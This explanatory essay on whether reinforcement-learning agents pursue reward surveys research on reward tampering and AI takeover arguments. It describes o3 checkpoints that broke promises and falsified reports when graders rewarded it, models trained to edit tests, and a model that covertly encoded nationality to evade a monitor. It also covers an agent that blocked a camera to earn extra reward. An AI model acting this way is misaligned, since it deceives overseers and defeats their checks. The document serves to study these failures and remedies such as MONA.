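Suppose that in the take-or-wait task, the path to state T always goes through a blue door, and a sign on the door shows the reward behind it. The learner has one weight for the colour and one for the sign, and their sum determines its probability of waiting. The two cues always appear together, so REINFORCE changes both weights by the same amount. If each weight rises from 0 to 2, the sum is 4 and the learner waits 98% of the time.

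Suppose this learner must now choose between a blue door with no sign and nothing behind it, and a white door with a sign showing a reward of 3. Both doors score 2, so the learner picks each half the time. If its weight for blue had started at 1 instead of 0, blue would still be ahead by 1, and the learner would pick the empty room 73% of the time. A learner that responded only to signs could have earned just as much in training.

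Subtracting a baseline from the return makes no difference here, because the baseline also changes both weights equally. So the choice between raw reward and prediction error doesn't determine what the trained learner will aim at.

This also happens in practice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right through a level instead of collecting the coin that earned it a reward.

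### Is reward the goal?

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that learners trained on long-term reward probably won't make reward their main goal. He uses "reward optimiser" to mean an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

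Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, which were mostly about rubbish and bins. Computations about the button gain strength only if they were already helping to steer the robot. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and the robot would then put less rubbish in the bin.

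Turner argues that agents selected for getting a lot of reward need not pursue it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as the blue door did. He adds that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without making fitness their goal. He also rejects arguments from convergence theorems, such as the one for Q-learning, because a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

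The point about selection seems right, but if training doesn't favour reward-seeking over rubbish-collecting, it doesn't favour rubbish-collecting either. Which one the learner ends up pursuing depends on which develops first and which works in more tasks. Turner concedes that training on a wide range of tasks may strengthen reward-seeking, since reward is what solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. He had also not yet analysed agents that start as pretrained language models.

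*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a very different conclusion about another kind of agent, one that infers its goal from data and then plans how to achieve it. Suppose we send such an agent a large reward whenever a room is clean. It can explain all its past rewards by supposing either that we wanted a clean room or that we wanted the reward to be sent. "No observation can refute" the second explanation, and an agent that accepts it has an incentive to take control of how its reward is sent.

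This conclusion also assumes that the agent has a wide enough range of actions to interfere with its reward and can get past the people trying to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the argument, lists the assumption that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a suboptimal one in any winnable game. Cohen asks in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* whether researchers could design agents that avoid the assumptions.

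Everitt, Kumar and Hutter address part of the problem in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They propose an agent that judges every plan by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from rewriting that function. Turner's robot leaves the button alone for a similar reason, but here the designer builds that reason in.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which kind of agent developers will build. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans explicitly for maximum reward, would seize control of its reward. A commenter on his later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* pointed out that tree search, which AlphaGo-style programs use to choose moves, also maximises reward directly. Language models trained with policy gradients are closer to the agents in Turner's argument, but they start with a lot of knowledge about how people train and test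 AI systems.

### Do language models seek a grader's approval?

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) studied o3's written reasoning at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model increasingly discussed how a task might be graded or monitored, even where its reasoning had not become longer. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which it said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks.

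A model may reason about a grader without the grader's preferences determining what the model does. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether those preferences affect behaviour by changing what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured how closely each copy's code matched the style its documents said the grader preferred.

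The design depends on the conflict between the grader and users. If the documents described only the grader's taste, a model that wanted to help users might infer that users shared it.

The team applied this method to four versions of o3 saved at successive stages of the same training run. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The models' choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

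A second experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its work. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

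In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was mostly honest when honesty would score well and mostly dishonest when it would not. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave similar results.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

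Some evidence also comes from models' internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily cheated tasks differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

These results count against a strong version of Turner's claim, at least for language models trained on many graded tasks, the case he was least sure about. They don't show that the models value reward for its own sake. A model might satisfy graders to protect some other goal, or because satisfying them has usually meant doing the task well. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count all of these as reward-seeking. They also studied only one production training run, mostly with short tasks.

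*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test that has the same difficulty. The prompt asked for one kind of number, odd or even, while a hint indicated that the other kind would earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early one or the released o3, sometimes even after the researchers told it that people would review such cases. One of the researchers said in the discussion that they still couldn't tell whether the model pursued reward as an end or as a means.

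The effect of safety training is also unclear. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested o3 on a task where it could falsify logs. Reasoning about grading and oversight appeared in 54.9% of answers before safety training and 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The researchers don't know whether the large drop reflects better motives or the model no longer writing these thoughts down.

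None of this comes close to the takeover of the reward process that Cohen and colleagues predict. The most similar behaviour is much smaller in scale, such as opening a grading script or editing a test file.

### Hidden incentives under a short horizon

A myopic agent has no reason to spend several steps gaining control of later rewards. Cohen and colleagues list myopia among the proposed remedies, though they have concerns about all of them. The simplest way to make an agent myopic is to set the discount factor to 0.

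Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this may not be enough. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A myopic learner should therefore defect every time, much as melioration leads people to the key with the shorter wait. The designers want that behaviour in this test, and REINFORCE with γ = 0 almost always passed.

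Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning rates. It runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still used γ = 0, but the learners often came to cooperate when populations were large and intervals were short.

The average reward shows why. If a learner cooperates with probability c on every step, its past cooperation adds c on average, its present cooperation subtracts c/2, and the game subtracts a fixed 0.5. The average reward is therefore (c − 1)/2, which rises from −0.5 for constant defection to 0 for constant cooperation. Each learner's own updates push c down, but copying the learners with the most reward pushes it up. Copying can raise c even if the program compares learners on a single step, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated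 on the previous step too.

Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes failed without any such selection. Its Q-values took no account of the previous choice. When the learner was mostly cooperating, a single defection earned a reward of 0.5, which raised the estimate for defection above the estimate for cooperation, so the learner switched to defecting. Further defections earned −0.5, which brought the estimate for defection back down. In 10 of 30 runs, this cycle kept the two estimates almost equal while the learner mostly cooperated. The learner failed only from a particular starting point, and otherwise always ended up defecting.

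Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner comes next instead of the one that cooperated. Context swapping stopped the failures of Q-learning and greatly reduced those of population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations.

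It did not work in a simulation of news recommendation. Recommending an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The program's task was only to predict clicks. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but also made it change the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among programs with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with population-based training had changed their users more than equally accurate programs trained without it.

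The simulation is crude, but this kind of selection is easy to introduce by accident. A company that tries several myopic recommenders and keeps the one with the best figures after a month is selecting for effects that last a month.

### Foresight from an overseer

A myopic agent is also of little use in tasks that need planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to get round this by having an overseer supply the foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

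immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. It plays the same part as γV(s′) in the TD target, except that it comes from the overseer's judgement and not from the rewards that follow.

The agent learns the best policy if the approval equals the expected discounted value of the next state under that policy. In the take-or-wait task, an overseer who knows that waiting leads to a reward of 3 gives waiting an approval of 2.7, so the agent waits.

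If the overseer expects the agent to drop the reward in T 70% of the time, as the earlier learner did, the approval for waiting is only 0.81, and the agent takes the immediate reward of 1. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent does at least as well as the policy on which the approval is based. Here it does slightly better, but it misses the 2.7 that ordinary reinforcement learning would find.

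They accept this drawback to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses one step to set up an undeserved reward at a later one. In their first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. A second model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same easy test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged.

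The MONA version used the same ratings and rewards, but the reward for the program no longer influenced how the model wrote tests. It earned less measured reward but did better on good tests the researchers had held back. The researchers had told both versions to act as bad programmers, because the model was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. The size of the gain may therefore not carry over to normal use.

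In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

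Ordinary reinforcement learning reached well above 0.4 without alerting the monitor. The model had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, and to read that tone when making the decision. MONA reached about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

The overseer's approval has to reflect whether a step looks sensible in advance, rather than how well it turned out. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The hidden signalling came back, because a negative tone also influenced the fixed copy.

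A third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent in a small grid world earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted one box in the hole, but the agent could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. An agent that looked one step ahead, with accurate approval, did what the designers wanted. With longer horizons, blocking the camera became more common. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering how to block the camera, because it also removed the behaviour from an agent that had already learned it.

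These tasks are small, and the two with language models have only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They also doubt that MONA could have produced AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder, because an overseer would have had no reason to approve of the move.

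MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. It also does not guarantee that an agent has no long-term aims, because a language model may already have some from earlier training. If a developer trained several versions with MONA and kept the one with the highest total reward, that selection could favour the strategies that MONA's updates leave unrewarded.
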